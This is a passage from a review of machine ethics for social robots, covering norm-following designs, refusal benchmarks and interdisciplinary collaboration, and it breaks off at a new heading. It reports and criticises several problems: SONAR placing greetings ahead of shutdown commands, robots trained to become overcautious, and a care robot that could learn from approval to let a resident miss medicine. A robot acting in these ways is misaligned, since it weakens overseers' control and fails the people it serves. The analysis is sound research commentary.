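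One reply is that a robot that matches people's conduct in familiar situations may not match it in new ones. A robot that only counts lives might agree with people about the switch case but disagree badly about the footbridge case, much like the patients with brain damage. Knowing the mechanism could warn designers of such failures. This is a fair point, but the mechanism they need to know is psychological, namely which features of a situation people notice and how intentions, causes and reasons enter into their judgments. Researchers can work most of this out from people's answers. Before anyone scanned a brain, they knew that people judge the two cases differently, and that difference prompted Greene's experiment.

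The other reply is that people can't always report their own reactions. Someone may politely tick "comfortable" on a questionnaire while a robot stands too close, and a sensor might detect the tension. Lawrence included skin conductance and pulse for this sort of reason. These signals show arousal more readily than its cause, though, and researchers can't tell from sweat whether a person is indignant or surprised. Brain scanners give more information about some processes, but people have to lie still inside them, so they can't be used during most encounters with a robot.

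The objection is therefore right that machine ethics does not need neuroscience. A team could write norms for a ward robot, test them on nurses and visitors and correct its mistakes without any brain data. Doing this without psychologists would be much harder, because nobody could have safely inferred the results of the experiments with the lift queue and the divided ten pounds from the human norm. Neuroscientists are still useful for checking psychological theories that designers might rely on, such as the idea that moral judgment is mostly calculation.

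## Robots built to follow explicit norms, 2015 to 2026

While psychologists were finding out how people judge robots, computer scientists were writing ethical rules and theories into software. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, surveyed the results. The five of them, ethicists and computer scientists in Zurich, searched eight databases and then followed up related work until they found nothing new. They counted 49 papers on 48 machines, although their table of ethical theories has 50 entries. (The Andersons' JEREMY and a second program based on Ross's duties come from one paper but have an entry each.)

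### What the survey found

Fifteen of the 50 entries use deontology, nine use consequentialism and eight combine the two. No machine relies on virtue ethics alone. These categories come from moral philosophy, and none is specifically for social norms. A 2017 paper by Malle and colleagues is listed under deontology, presumably because norms look like rules. However, Malle's norms depend on what a community does and demands.

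More than half of the papers contain no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a few example scenarios. The rest divide about equally between tests and formal proofs. A proof can show that a machine meets its specification, but not that the specification is right. Tests compare a machine's answers with correct ones, which researchers took from ordinary people, experts or the law. Tolmeijer and colleagues see problems with all of these sources. Most people in large parts of the world once accepted slavery, experts disagree, and the law doesn't cover most everyday questions. The choice is somewhat easier for social norms, since the opinions of ordinary people are part of what makes a norm exist.

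About a quarter of the researchers used a robot, either physical or simulated. The survey doesn't count physical robots that dealt with people, but their share must be smaller. Roughly three-quarters of the machines needed a person to prepare their input, and fewer than 17% let users give feedback. Hardly any could account for cultural differences or a society's preferences. A robot on a hospital ward would need to handle input that no one had prepared, accept feedback from users, and account for these differences and preferences.

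The survey covers only systems whose main purpose is ethical behaviour. Roboticists who mainly wanted their machines to be polite or predictable often worked outside machine ethics, and the survey's table omits both the design described next and its predecessors.

### Football in a meadow

In *Norms, Institutions, and Robots* (2018), Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, roboticists at Örebro University in Sweden, described norms separately from the robots that follow them. They did this because manufacturers don't know where their robots will end up, and building a different robot for every set of norms would be uneconomical.

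They call a set of norms for a type of social situation an institution. It has four parts: roles, actions, artifacts and the norms that connect them. In football, the roles include player, goalkeeper and referee, and the artifacts include a ball and two goals. A norm consists of a qualifier, such as "must" or "before", and one or more statements about who does what to what:

must((goalkeeper, defend, own goal))

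before((customer, pays, money), (waiter, serves, food))

The first of these is an obligation, and the second is a modal norm, which governs where, when or in what order people do things. A third kind, cardinality norms, limits how many agents can have a role, for example one goalkeeper per team.

The institution does not include any particular player or ball. A separate description, the domain, lists the actual agents and objects and what each agent can do with each object. A grounding connects the institution to the domain. When children play football in a meadow, for example, they can ground the goalposts in two trees and the role of goalkeeper in a child named Tom. Robots at RoboCup, an international robot football competition, could play under the same institution with a different grounding.

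With the framework designed by Tomic and colleagues, a hospital could write one norm for all its deliveries: the courier announces itself to the patient before it enters the room. A human porter would ground "announce" in knocking, and a robot without arms would ground it in a chime. If the robot's planner considered opening the door before sounding the chime, the software could detect the violation and look for a sequence in the right order. The framework is also designed to carry out the plan. Tomic and colleagues worked through a simple trading example and then demonstrated the framework with real robots.

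The idea of an institution comes from social science. The paper cites the economist Douglass North, who described institutions as the rules of the game in a society, and Rom Harré and Paul Secord, who defined a role by what is proper for a person in a particular category. It also describes institutions as mechanisms that define and uphold norms, but its formal definition covers only the defining. The definition doesn't include sanctions, degrees of strength or beliefs about what others expect, so it represents the content of a norm without the social pressure behind it.

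The formal version also gives each agent only one role at a time, whereas a nurse may be in charge of a ward and also be the cousin of a patient on it. Somebody also has to decide which institution applies, and people don't always announce it as children do when they are going to play football. A corridor can become a place of mourning, for example, without anyone saying so.

### SONAR and the meaning of "too close"

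A robot also needs to know what the words in a norm mean. People expect others to keep a proper distance in conversation, but they don't specify it in centimetres. *SONAR* (Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad, 2024) handles this with fuzzy logic, which allows a statement to be true to some degree. A distance of two metres might be "low" to a degree of 0.8 and "medium" to 0.2.

SONAR is control software that works with different kinds of social robot. The researchers tried it on Nao, the small humanoid that the Andersons had used for their medication reminders. It works in a repeating cycle:

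1. Small programs collect data from the cameras and microphones. Other programs combine the data several times a second into beliefs, such as that Davide has said hello.
2. Fuzzy rules interpret the situation. If somebody is two metres away and talking, the situation might count as sociable to a degree of 0.8 and as negative to a degree of 0.2.
3. A central program works out which obligations and prohibitions apply. The robot should greet a person it hasn't greeted yet, for example, and it shouldn't bring up a topic before it has done so.
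4. The central program chooses goals and plans that respect these norms.
5. Before the robot acts, further rules adjust how it acts, such as the volume, pitch and speed of its voice.

A language model in the GPT family generated the robot's answers in conversation. The norms were in the rules outside the model, where a person could read and change them.

The central program follows the belief-desire-intention model, which computer scientists derived from the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of how people reason about what to do. Beliefs are the information the robot treats as true, and desires are its goals. An intention is a plan the robot has committed to, which in the software means little more than that the program has started carrying it out. The designers also fixed the order in which the program considers different matters. They put greeting people ahead of commands to the robot,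 including the command to shut down, though a hospital would surely want commands to come first.

Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad classified the social meaning of situations using eight dimensions from psychology, including duty, sociality and deception. Psychologists had measured how these dimensions correlate with visible features of situations in the United States and Austria. In the Austrian sample, duty correlated at 0.60 with working or studying and at −0.31 with television and films. These correlations are a useful but rough basis for rules, because a correlation of 0.60 leaves many exceptions, such as people who study for fun. They also concern how people perceive a situation, not what they demand of each other in it, so obligations such as greeting people first had to come from another source.

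### How SONAR adapts

SONAR can adjust the meaning of a fuzzy word such as "medium" for a new society. It represents the word by four distances, which mark the corners of a trapezoid. The word applies fully between the two inner distances and not at all outside the two outer ones. Between each outer distance and the nearest inner one, the degree to which the word applies rises or falls in a straight line.

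In an invented example, the robot starts with outer limits of 0.6 and 1.8 metres and inner limits of 1.0 and 1.4 metres. A distance of 0.8 metres is then medium to a degree of (0.8 − 0.6) ÷ (1.0 − 0.6) = 0.5. The robot joins a group whose members stand 0.8 metres apart on average in friendly conversation, with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. Once it has enough observations, the software first stretches the whole scale if any of them fall outside it. It then moves the inner part of the trapezoid towards the average and changes its width to match the standard deviation. Ideally, the inner limits end up at 0.75 and 0.85 metres, which makes 0.8 metres fully medium.

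In computer simulations of different societies, this method learned adequate behaviour from relatively little data. However, it doesn't learn new fuzzy rules, obligations or prohibitions. A robot that joined a group where the eldest person speaks first could learn how far to stand from her, but it couldn't learn to let her speak first. The method also treats people's average behaviour as the norm. In a crowded waiting room, people sit closer together than any of them would like, and a robot that learned from them would crowd people elsewhere too.

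The researchers also had people chat with Nao in the laboratory, and published data from 50 conversations. Participants found the interaction more positive and enjoyable with SONAR than with a comparison robot, and they trusted the robot more. But besides lacking norms, the comparison robot never took the initiative, for example by starting a conversation about something it had just seen. People may have preferred SONAR because it was livelier. A robot that takes the initiative but ignores norms would have been a better comparison.

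### A care robot that bends its rules

Ramanayake and Nallur returned to the Andersons' medication problem in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024). In their simulation, a robot reminds an elderly resident to take her medicine. She postpones the reminder once and then acknowledges it, but the robot detects that she hasn't taken the medicine. It can report this to a care worker immediately, record it and wait for the next dose, or remind her again.

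The robot has two fixed rules. It must not disobey the resident, and it must report her if she acknowledges a reminder without taking the medicine. The second rule would make the robot report a missed vitamin tablet as promptly as a missed heart drug. The designers therefore let the robot bend a rule when doing so would benefit her.

It first estimates how each option affects her autonomy and her wellbeing. An immediate report counts against her autonomy as much as disobeying her would. Each reminder adds the same amount to wellbeing but takes more from autonomy than the last. The wellbeing estimate falls as the medicine becomes more important and as she misses more doses.

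The robot then applies two tests, and it bends the rule only if the option passes both. One test compares the option with the robot's "character", which consists of settings for the weight given to autonomy, the weight given to wellbeing and the acceptable level of risk. The higher the setting for autonomy, the smaller the gain in autonomy needed to justify bending a rule. The other test looks up the most similar cases in a collection judged by a care practitioner with more than ten years' experience. Each judgment records how acceptable the action was and which value the practitioner had in mind. A robot with a high setting for autonomy might therefore just record the missed vitamin tablet, if the practitioner had accepted this in similar cases.

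The design borrows from virtue ethics the ideas that character is central to moral evaluation and that people learn to act well by observing virtuous people. Ramanayake and Nallur admit that virtue ethics is imprecise by nature and hard to program. Their solution leaves out much of the theory, including the years of practice through which, in Aristotle's account, people acquire a character. The robot's character is instead set in advance. A single practitioner represents the virtuous people, and the robot searches for similar cases instead of using practical wisdom to see what is different about a new one.

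Even so, the settings solve a problem the Andersons' method had with local norms. Their learning program couldn't accept opposite verdicts on the same case, but two care homes could run this robot with different settings and get different answers. The robot can also list the earlier cases that influenced a decision, so a care worker could check whether they were similar to the current one.

The researchers asked ethicists to look for shortcomings in the robot's responses. But the resident was also a program, so the simulation shows what the robot would do, but not whether a real resident would feel respected.

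### Could social feedback be enough?

All three designs require somebody to write norms down. In 2018, the roboticists Matthias Rolf, Nigel Crook and Jochen Steil proposed that robots instead learn socially acceptable behaviour gradually from people's social responses, much as a child does. They thought researchers were wasting effort on dilemmas that even humans disagree about, and should ask what behaviour people find socially acceptable. They didn't think ordinary reinforcement learning was enough, and suggested giving robots something like needs, which would connect the rewards to goals.

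One good argument for letting robots learn from people's reactions is that designers often guess wrong. In the lift study, a designer who followed the human norm would have put the robot in the queue, but a robot that learned from reactions could have found the better place outside it.

The medication problem is a harder test. The resident will probably be pleased if the robot drops the subject and annoyed if it reminds her again. The care worker in the simulation reviews the records only several times a week, so her disapproval would arrive days later, after the robot had received many friendly reactions for keeping quiet. A robot that learned from these reactions alone would learn to let the resident miss her medicine. To avoid this, a designer would have to give the care worker's opinion extra weight or set a limit on missed doses. Either would be a decision about what matters, and learning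 from feedback alone was supposed to make such decisions unnecessary.

Feedback also depends on who gives it. Ramanayake and Nallur point out that there is no guarantee that a system will learn to act ethically if it has no definition of ethical behaviour. In a care home where the staff laugh at a confused resident, the robot would get the most approval by joining in. Social feedback therefore seems suitable for matters such as where to stand or how loudly to speak, where mistakes do little harm and the person affected reacts immediately, but it can't replace explicit norms elsewhere.

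### Robots that refuse a command

More recent work often trains or tests software in simulated environments that other researchers can use. Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, built one for robots that receive unsafe commands. In one example, a supervisor tells a robot to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity. The robot can comply, ask for clarification or suggest something else. It can also refuse in four ways: plainly, with an explanation, with an explanation that expresses concern, or with an explanation and an alternative, such as fetching a dolly.

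The simulated robot receives only an uncertain estimate of the risk, and asking for clarification halves the uncertainty. The simulated human has a level of trust and a mood, which change with what the robot does. To make these changes realistic, the researchers had people read short stories about robots and rate the robots' responses, then fitted the formulas for these changes to the ratings. Participants rated refusals that offered an alternative as the safest and most trustworthy, and refusals that expressed concern as the most empathic.

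The researchers then trained robots by reinforcement learning. One method, action masking, eliminated unsafe compliance, which is largely to be expected because it removes the option to comply when the risk is high. Another method, which penalised violations during training, made robots too cautious. Explaining refusals helped maintain trust. However, the robots' reward included a bonus for explanations and for the two friendlier styles, so their use of these styles is weak evidence that the styles work.

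The description of how trust affects refusals also seems to contain a mistake. The threshold for refusing starts at 0.5 and rises as trust and mood fall:

threshold = 0.5 + c₁ × (1 − trust) + c₂ × (1 − mood)

Kuzmenko and Shvai write that low trust makes the robot more likely to refuse. But low trust raises the risk threshold, and their rule-based robots refuse when the estimated risk is above that threshold, so low trust should make them refuse less often. If both constants are 0.2, trust is 0.4 and mood is 0.6, the threshold becomes 0.5 + 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.7. A robot that would normally refuse a command with a risk of 0.6 would then obey it because the person giving the command is unhappy with the robot. A robot should not obey a dangerous command for that reason, even though some people give in to an angry boss.

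### Ranking norms

In *MoralityGym*, Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026) addressed how to score an agent when norms conflict. They created 98 simulated dilemmas modelled on the trolley problem and adapted Paul Bello and Malle's description of norms. The designer ranks the norms, and the score weights higher norms so heavily that even a small improvement on one outweighs perfect adherence to all the norms below it.

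In one dilemma, a trolley will kill five people if the agent does nothing, three others if it flips a switch, and only a bystander if it pushes that bystander onto the track. One norm prohibits harming someone personally, and the other requires minimising deaths. In the researchers' example settings, the higher norm has a weight of 200 and the lower a weight of 1. The scores below follow from their formula, on a scale from 0 to 1.

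| What the agent does | Deaths | Score if avoiding personal harm ranks first | Score if minimising deaths ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Flips the switch | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Pushes the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

The ranking works as intended, since the best action changes with the order of the norms. However, when avoiding personal harm comes first, the scores for letting five people die and letting three die differ by only 0.002. That difference is easy to miss in the overall score, so it is sensible that the software also reports a score for each norm. A third norm would make the difference even easier to miss, because the highest weight would rise to 20,200.

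Standard methods for training safe agents had clear limitations on these tasks. For social norms, though, the most important change is to the definition. Bello and Malle's description includes a norm's prevalence in a community, which Rosen and colleagues replaced with how well the agent itself follows the norm. This is reasonable for a benchmark in which the designer supplies the norms, but it leaves the community out of the definition. The strict ranking also fits everyday norms badly, since in a library, for example, neither silence nor helpfulness always comes first.

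### Checking a request before acting

A robot in a real building more often faces requests that rest on a false assumption. *WSM-Aware HRI* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for such assumptions before the robot acts. For example, a person who asks a robot to put out a fire with water is assuming that the fire isn't electrical.

The system first has a large language model list the assumptions behind the request. The model assigns each possible problem to one of five types: the instruction makes no sense, the objects aren't suitable, the timing or order is wrong, the action would violate a social or ethical norm, or another user wants something different. It also specifies what evidence would show whether each assumption is true. The system then looks for that evidence in the robot's cameras and other sensors, and in outside sources such as smart devices, access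 records and the institution's rules. If an assumption is false, the robot can ask, refuse, offer a safe alternative or negotiate between users.

This division of labour is sensible because the language model supplies the common sense that earlier designers had to write down rule by rule, and the system checks the model's suggestions before using them. On a ward, the model might infer that a nurse who sends the robot into a room assumes that visitors are welcome there, and a note in the patient's record could confirm or contradict that assumption. The check works well for recorded norms, but an unwritten norm leaves no access record, so in many cases the system would still depend on the model's unchecked suggestions.

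The researchers tested whether the system could identify the problem in ten everyday cases, and report that it produced the expected results. Ten cases are enough to show that the idea works, but not how often the system would fail in a year on a ward. The test also doesn't establish how people feel about a robot that questions their instructions.

### Who goes first at the crossing

Some norms operate too quickly for anyone to ask questions. When a pedestrian and a car approach the same crossing, each adjusts to the other within seconds. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, using a computer game in which 96 people played 3,456 rounds.

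One player controls a pedestrian and the other a vehicle, and both use keys to speed up or slow down. Each starts with 50 points and loses some for every moment spent changing speed. Whoever crosses first gets another 50. A collision erases both scores and deducts 100 points from the vehicle's player and 150 from the pedestrian's player.

By comparing successful rounds with unsuccessful ones, the researchers found three principles of good coordination:

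- Outcome predictability: it becomes clear early who will go first. The researchers measured uncertainty by entropy. If one outcome has a probability of 90% and the only other has 10%, the entropy is about 0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit for even odds.
- Value alignment: one player gives way and the other accepts. The researchers expressed each player's concern for the other as an angle, from 0° for complete selfishness to 90° for complete altruism. In good rounds the two angles add up to about 90°.
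- Advantage awareness: the player with the better position or speed goes first.

The researchers then tested five language models, including GPT-5.4-Mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on 6,924 moments from the recorded games. Without added guidance, three models raised the risk of collision and gained nothing. A fourth crossed first more often but took more risks, and GPT-5.4-Mini was safe but too cautious. Instructing the models to infer the other player's intentions first didn't help much, and telling them to avoid risk made them overcautious. All five did better when the prompt contained the three principles.

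In these tests the other player was a recording and couldn't react. Language models are also too slow to play in real time, so the researchers transferred the behaviour to smaller, faster programs and had people play against them. The version with the principles scored nearly four times as much as a baseline strategy, and 43% more than pairs of humans. The comparison with humans is more informative, because a weak baseline is easy to beat.

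This is the best evidence so far that writing norms down explicitly can improve how machines and people coordinate, although it comes from a keyboard game rather than a street. It is less clear whether the principles are social norms under the 2019 definition. The researchers looked for principles that produce high scores, not for what people demand of one another, and players had a selfish reason to avoid a collision regardless of what others thought of them.

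The principle about advantage also works against pedestrians. Even from equal positions, the vehicle was more likely to cross first, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the larger penalty for pedestrians. A self-driving car that learned this pattern would predict that people on foot will give way because they have more to lose. Many drivers already behave this way, and many towns have installed crossings to prevent it.

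## How the collaborations were organised, and what studies of them found

Building a norm-following robot involves many small ethical decisions, such as whose judgments to collect and how heavily to penalise a rude answer. Who makes them depends largely on how the team works. Philosophers who join after the engineers have finished can comment on these decisions but can hardly change them. Since 2014, several groups have tried to bring the disciplines together earlier, and a few researchers have studied the results.

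### The robophilosophy conferences

The philosopher Johanna Seibt and two colleagues held the first conference on robophilosophy at Aarhus University in Denmark in August 2014. They chose the name because they thought social robots raised questions in every branch of philosophy, not only ethics. The programme, Aarhus University's *Robophilosophy* (2014), mentions 46 talks. As far as the organisers knew, researchers from all the major branches of philosophy had never before met to discuss such robots.

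The speakers also included roboticists and a psychologist. Hiroshi Ishiguro, who builds androids that look as human as possible, suggested that philosophers and cognitive scientists use them as testbeds for studying human nature. Wendell Wallach, who co-wrote *Moral Machines*, asked whether building such machines really helps philosophers understand ethics or whether the field's pioneers had exaggerated this benefit. The philosopher John Sullins wanted to separate what people mean by machine morality in open discussion from what engineers can put into a design.

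The organisers describe robophilosophy as philosophy "of, for, and by social robotics". Researchers reflect on what robots mean for society (*of*), help to develop the robots (*for*), and use robots to re-examine old assumptions, such as the idea that only conscious beings can act socially (*by*). Researchers work with engineers mainly in philosophy *for* social robotics, which the organisers say has grown since about 2016.

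The sixth Robophilosophy Conference, in 2024, had 174 contributors from 26 countries and 39 disciplines, according to the preface to its proceedings, *Social Robots with AI*. Over a third of them had trained in technical or scientific fields. About half of the workshops and session talks presented joint work by technical researchers and people from the humanities or social sciences. In 2014, most contributors belonged to traditional university departments. By 2024, most of those from the humanities and social sciences also belonged to an interdisciplinary centre or project team.

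These figures are encouraging, but they come from the organisers and describe people who chose to attend an interdisciplinary conference. The preface doesn't give the share of joint talks in 2014, so it is hard to tell how much collaboration has grown. The wider literature is less balanced. In *Ethics of Social Robotics*, the roboticist Carme Torras writes that robotics researchers wrote most of the work on the subject, and that philosophers and social scientists joined their teams only recently. She thinks this is why so many papers discuss one robot and one user and neglect the effects on society.

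The organisers of the seventh Robophilosophy Conference, in Dublin in August 2026, also invited researchers from law, economics, ecology and climate science. In their announcement, *Connected Futures*, they ask how to design robots that respect human dignity and how automation will change work and caring relationships. These questions are broader than that of when a robot may interrupt a conversation, which a team could answer within a single project.

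### Integrative Social Robotics

Seibt also proposed a way to organise such projects. *Integrative Robo-Ethics* (Fleres, Veling and colleagues, 2023) summarises the problem as she saw it. Engineers have no academic training in ethics, while humanities scholars with expertise in ethical and social norms don't know what current robots can do. Legislators rely on ethics councils whose members come from fields such as philosophy and political science and know little about robotics. Technology also develops faster than researchers can publish studies of its effects, so ethicists tend to get the facts they need late.

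In 2018, Johanna Seibt and her colleagues complained that robotics researchers investigate what social robots can do, and ethicists deliberate only afterwards about what the robots should do. They wanted teams to ask both questions "from the very beginning", an approach Seibt calls Integrative Social Robotics. The philosopher Jakob Stenseke quotes the passage in *Interdisciplinary Confusion and Resolution in the Context of Moral Machines* (2022).

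Seibt, Malene Damholdt and Christina Vestergaard set out five principles in a 2020 article, *Integrative social robotics, value-driven design, and transdisciplinarity*. In plain terms, they ask a team to:

- design a social interaction, of which the robot is only one part
- include every relevant discipline from start to finish
- describe the interaction from each participant's point of view as well as an observer's
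- treat the setting as part of what the interaction is
- put values first

The principle about values includes a strict rule that social robots may only do what humans should do but can't. For example, somebody should perhaps sit with a sleepless care-home resident all night, but the staff can't, so a robot might. The staff can chat with residents over tea, so a robot shouldn't take that over. "Can't" is hard to interpret, though, because a home with too few employees can't spare anyone for tea either. The team would then have to decide whether to accept the staffing level as given or object to it.

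Kerstin Fischer, Seibt and colleagues tried out the principles in *Integrative Social Robotics Hands-on* (2020). An interdisciplinary team discussed them in relation to three uses for a robot in a Danish care facility. The team was already following user-centred design and had only a short exposure to the new method, so this was a weak test of an approach whose main requirement is to involve everyone from the start.

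### A philosopher in the laboratory

Fleres and colleagues think there is still little guidance on how to carry out such an approach. They tried something simpler and placed a philosopher in robotics laboratories. Antonio Fleres spent three months in a British laboratory in 2017 and more than three months in a French one in 2018. He went to group meetings, talked to researchers during the day and took part in experiments. In 2019 he also made one-day visits to two laboratories in Italy.

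During these visits he gave a seminar on a draft report to the European Parliament about civil law rules for robotics. The draft proposed a code of conduct for robotics engineers and a new legal status, "electronic person", for the most autonomous robots. Afterwards, 57 participants, ranging from master's students to professors, filled in a questionnaire with multiple-choice and open questions. Three-quarters of them considered themselves robotics researchers.

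| Question | Yes | No | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had you heard of the draft report before this seminar? | 42% | 56% | 2% |
| Have you met ethical dilemmas in developing robots? | 33% | 63% | 4% |
| Can social robots pose real risks for humans? | 47% | 39% | 14% |

When asked who is responsible for a robot's behaviour, 62% of participants said several parties share responsibility, and 15% put it mainly on the programmers. The open answers about ethics fell into four groups. Some participants thought ethics irrelevant because robots pose no special risk, and one asked what harm a talking robot could do compared with an automated 36-ton truck. Some valued ethics because it would help users accept robots. Others considered it essential to the field, often because they worried about privacy or lonely users. The rest thought robotics should be ethical simply because people should be. Fleres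 and colleagues don't report how many people held each view.

Many participants found the code of conduct too vague. One asked whose "best interest" it meant, and another asked who would interpret it. These questions are especially relevant to machine ethics because, although the code was written for humans, programmers have to ask roughly the same questions about any norm for a machine. Fleres and colleagues answer that ethical principles are theoretical by nature and that roboticists lack the training to interpret them, but they concede that the code should have explained how to apply its principles.

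The study has several weaknesses. Fleres and colleagues write that a majority denied that social robots pose a real risk, but by their own figures more people said yes than no. The seminar included philosophical criticisms of the draft report, so the overwhelming opposition to electronic personhood may partly reflect what participants had just heard. Fleres and colleagues consider the figure for ethical dilemmas, a third, to be high, but it is hard to interpret because students have had little time to meet a dilemma and people without training in ethics may not recognise one.

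The researchers conclude that placing a philosopher in a laboratory helps both sides understand each other. This is plausible, but they didn't measure anyone's understanding before and after, or compare these laboratories with others that had no philosopher.

### An ethicist on a project team

In a project on collaborative robots, or cobots, an ethicist and social scientist had a more demanding role than that of a visitor, who doesn't share responsibility for what a laboratory builds. Cobots are robotic arms designed to work safely next to people. The team wanted to "democratise" them by making them easier for untrained people to use. It ran workshops in a factory training centre and in a makerspace, a shared workshop with equipment such as 3D printers. The ethicist took part, observed and talked to the other team members.

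The ethicist had less to do than one might expect. The team had decided on most of its values before the ethicist joined, and its members already knew the usual controversies about robots. One trainer, tired of people's science-fiction fears, told them to call the cobot a repetitive precision positioning machine. Warnings about harms that might occur years later seemed out of place among colleagues trying to solve that month's problems. The ethicist also lacked the technical knowledge to foresee which ethical issues the next step would raise.

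The project's own buzzword, "democratising" cobots, turned out to be its most useful tool. Several roboticists took it to mean finding more uses for cobots, which required them to reinterpret safety rules. One member thought it meant changing who decides on a robot's design. For the trainers, it came to mean ordinary people growing familiar with robots. Because people understood the word differently, asking about it led to conversations about power and access that a list of ethical principles would probably not have started.

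The ethicist also said that working towards a project's goals makes it harder to criticise them. Publishing the criticism separately avoids this problem, but it places all the moral responsibility on the designers, even though the ethicist helped them. The ethicist thought an outside critic might achieve more when a large company is about to deploy a system that threatens basic rights.

This is one person's account of their own work, and the roboticists might have described it differently. It still shows a practical difficulty with asking, from the start of a project, what robots should do. The idea of democratising cobots had also helped the team get funding, so some of the project's values were set before it had money to pay an ethicist. To influence those values, the ethicist would have had to help write the funding application.

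### Disciplinary capture in both directions

To explain why such collaborations go wrong, Stenseke distinguishes two approaches to machine ethics. In the engineering approach, researchers explore what kind of morality they can implement in a computer system. In the philosophical approach, they ask what such systems ought to do and which ones people ought to build. Philosophers can ignore technical limits, so they speculate about machines that nobody can build. Computer scientists can ignore ethical arguments, so they reduce moral problems to optimisation problems and solve those.

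Collaboration can lead to disciplinary capture, in which one discipline takes over the joint work. Stenseke takes this concept from Brister (2016). Capture can happen without anyone intending it, because researchers learn the habits of their discipline so thoroughly that they no longer notice them.

When engineering captures a project, the typical result is what Stenseke calls computational simplification. Computer scientists usually get results by building a system and running experiments on it, so they simplify a moral phenomenon until they can compute it. The philosopher on such a team may add a few reflections on the finished system's consequences without ever discussing whether anyone should have built it. Stenseke considers this a form of ethics washing, the use of ethics for show.

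As evidence, he points out that more than half of the 50 systems surveyed by Tolmeijer and her colleagues use deontology, consequentialism or both. Deontological rules resemble a program's if-then statements, and consequentialist utility resembles the reward in reinforcement learning. But both theories are also prominent in moral philosophy, so philosophers working alone might have chosen them too. MoralityGym is a clearer example of simplification, because its designers left the community out of their definition of a norm.

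Philosophers can also take over a project. In what Stenseke calls conceptual obfuscation, they insist on rich concepts, such as autonomy or consciousness, that nobody can translate into a formal language. In moral gatekeeping, they argue that machines cannot be moral because they lack some property that cannot be computed. He fears this could lead politicians to impose moratoriums without regard for the technical facts.

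A philosopher who says that a machine lacks something essential may be right, and is not necessarily gatekeeping. The argument becomes a problem if it ends discussion of tasks that don't require the missing property. For instance, a robot can wait its turn without being conscious, even though it might need consciousness to deserve blame.

Stenseke describes only two sides, but work on social norms also involves psychologists and social scientists, who can dominate a project too. For example, the Navy-funded project on moral competence concentrated on what people expect of one another, a question psychologists can answer with experiments, and paid much less attention to whether those expectations are justified.

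### Ten topics and a tea robot

To prevent capture, Stenseke proposes that collaborators state their assumptions openly. He adapts Baalen and Boon's "metacognitive scaffold", a set of questions that help experts notice how their own discipline produces knowledge. His version covers ten topics: consciousness, autonomy, rationality, normative ethics, metaethics, implementation, technology, research aim, justification, and technological assessment (how realistic the machine is). Most topics have one question, but metaethics, the study of what morality is, has five.

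In a hypothetical example, an engineer and a philosopher are developing a robot that offers tea in a care home lounge. The robot should serve everyone without interrupting conversations.

| Topic | The engineer's assumption | The philosopher's assumption | What they have to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | The robot works without supervision | An autonomous agent sets its own principles | Which word to use in the funding application |
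| How to evaluate morality | Residents rate the robot's behaviour | Good reasons support its behaviour | Whether popular behaviour can still be wrong |
| Research aim | A working robot and an experiment | A judgment on whether the home should have one | Whether "don't build it" is an acceptable result |
| Justification | The staff are short of time | Tea may be a resident's only conversation that day | Who pours the tea |
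| Technological assessment | The robot can detect speech but not mood | The robot can tell a serious talk from small talk | Which rules the robot can follow |

The answers could change the design considerably. The philosopher might have proposed that the robot never interrupt a serious conversation, but the team now knows the robot couldn't follow this rule. The robot could wait for a long pause instead, and residents could say whether that is good enough. If the team takes the worry about lonely residents seriously, the robot could push the trolley while a carer pours and talks to them.

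The question about the research aim probably matters most. If nobody asks it, the engineer will assume that the project is meant to produce a robot, and the philosopher will learn of this assumption too late to object.

The list leaves out which community's expectations the robot should follow, an important question for a project on social norms. Social norms appear only as part of one possible view of the nature of ethics. People in this lounge may expect the oldest resident to get her tea first, and neither the engineer nor the philosopher would learn that by examining their own assumptions.

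Stenseke calls the list of questions a starting point and reports no trial of it with a real team. Someone could test it by giving the questions to half of a group of new projects and later having outsiders compare all the designs. Such a trial might show that openness isn't enough, because an engineer who controls the budget can state every assumption honestly and still get his way. Stenseke accepts that making assumptions explicit won't resolve every conflict.

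### Computational ethics

In 2022, 20 researchers, including psychologists, philosophers, economists, computer scientists and both Andersons, proposed a different way to divide the work. Their paper, *Computational ethics* (Awad, Levine and colleagues), drew on David Marr, who described vision as a process that turns one kind of information into another and wanted the description to be exact enough to program. His approach helped engineers build machines that see, and the engineers' difficulties suggested new hypotheses about human vision. Awad and colleagues hope for a similar exchange between people who build ethical machines and people who study human morality.

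Their plan is based on reflective equilibrium, the back-and-forth between principles and cases that the Andersons had used on a small scale. The computational version is a loop:

1. Researchers write moral principles as logic, formulas or code.
2. They collect judgments about particular cases from representative samples of experts and the public, and express these as numbers.
3. They compare the principles with the judgments on test cases, which may be invented, simulated or real.
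4. Where the two conflict, they revise or give up one of them.
5. They repeat the process, because new cases will reveal new conflicts.

For example, a program that matches kidney donors to patients might be designed to achieve as many transplants as possible. Several ways of matching them often achieve the same maximum, so the program needs another rule to choose between them. Suppose the researchers give priority to patients in better general health, which seems reasonable. Testing then shows that poorer patients receive fewer kidneys, because poverty has left them with more illnesses. The researchers realise that they have a concern about fairness that nobody had written down. They then add it to the principles and test the program again.

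Some of this research could help with social norms. Awad and colleagues describe work on universalisation, a way people judge an action that no existing rule covers. People consider how many others would want to do the same, estimate what would happen if all of them did, and judge the action by the result. For example, if one care-home resident moves her chair into the corridor for the light, the tea robot can still get past, but it couldn't if a dozen residents wanted to do the same and all did. A robot that could make this calculation might recognise the problem before the home had any norm about chairs.

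In this plan, psychologists supply data on human judgment, philosophers supply principles, and computer scientists put both into a comparable form. But every contribution has to be computational. Awad and colleagues write that cultural traits and biases matter to computational ethics only when researchers embed them in mathematical models. An anthropologist who spent a year in the care home's lounge could therefore contribute nothing until somebody turned her notes into a model. Stenseke would presumably call this capture by engineering, even though philosophers and psychologists helped to design the plan.

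Awad and colleagues raise the open question of whether an emphasis on algorithms could lead researchers to neglect ethical concepts that are hard to formalise. They answer that computational ethics should complement existing research, not replace it. This is reasonable as long as the other research still gets funding and attention.

### Could the data overwhelm the principles?

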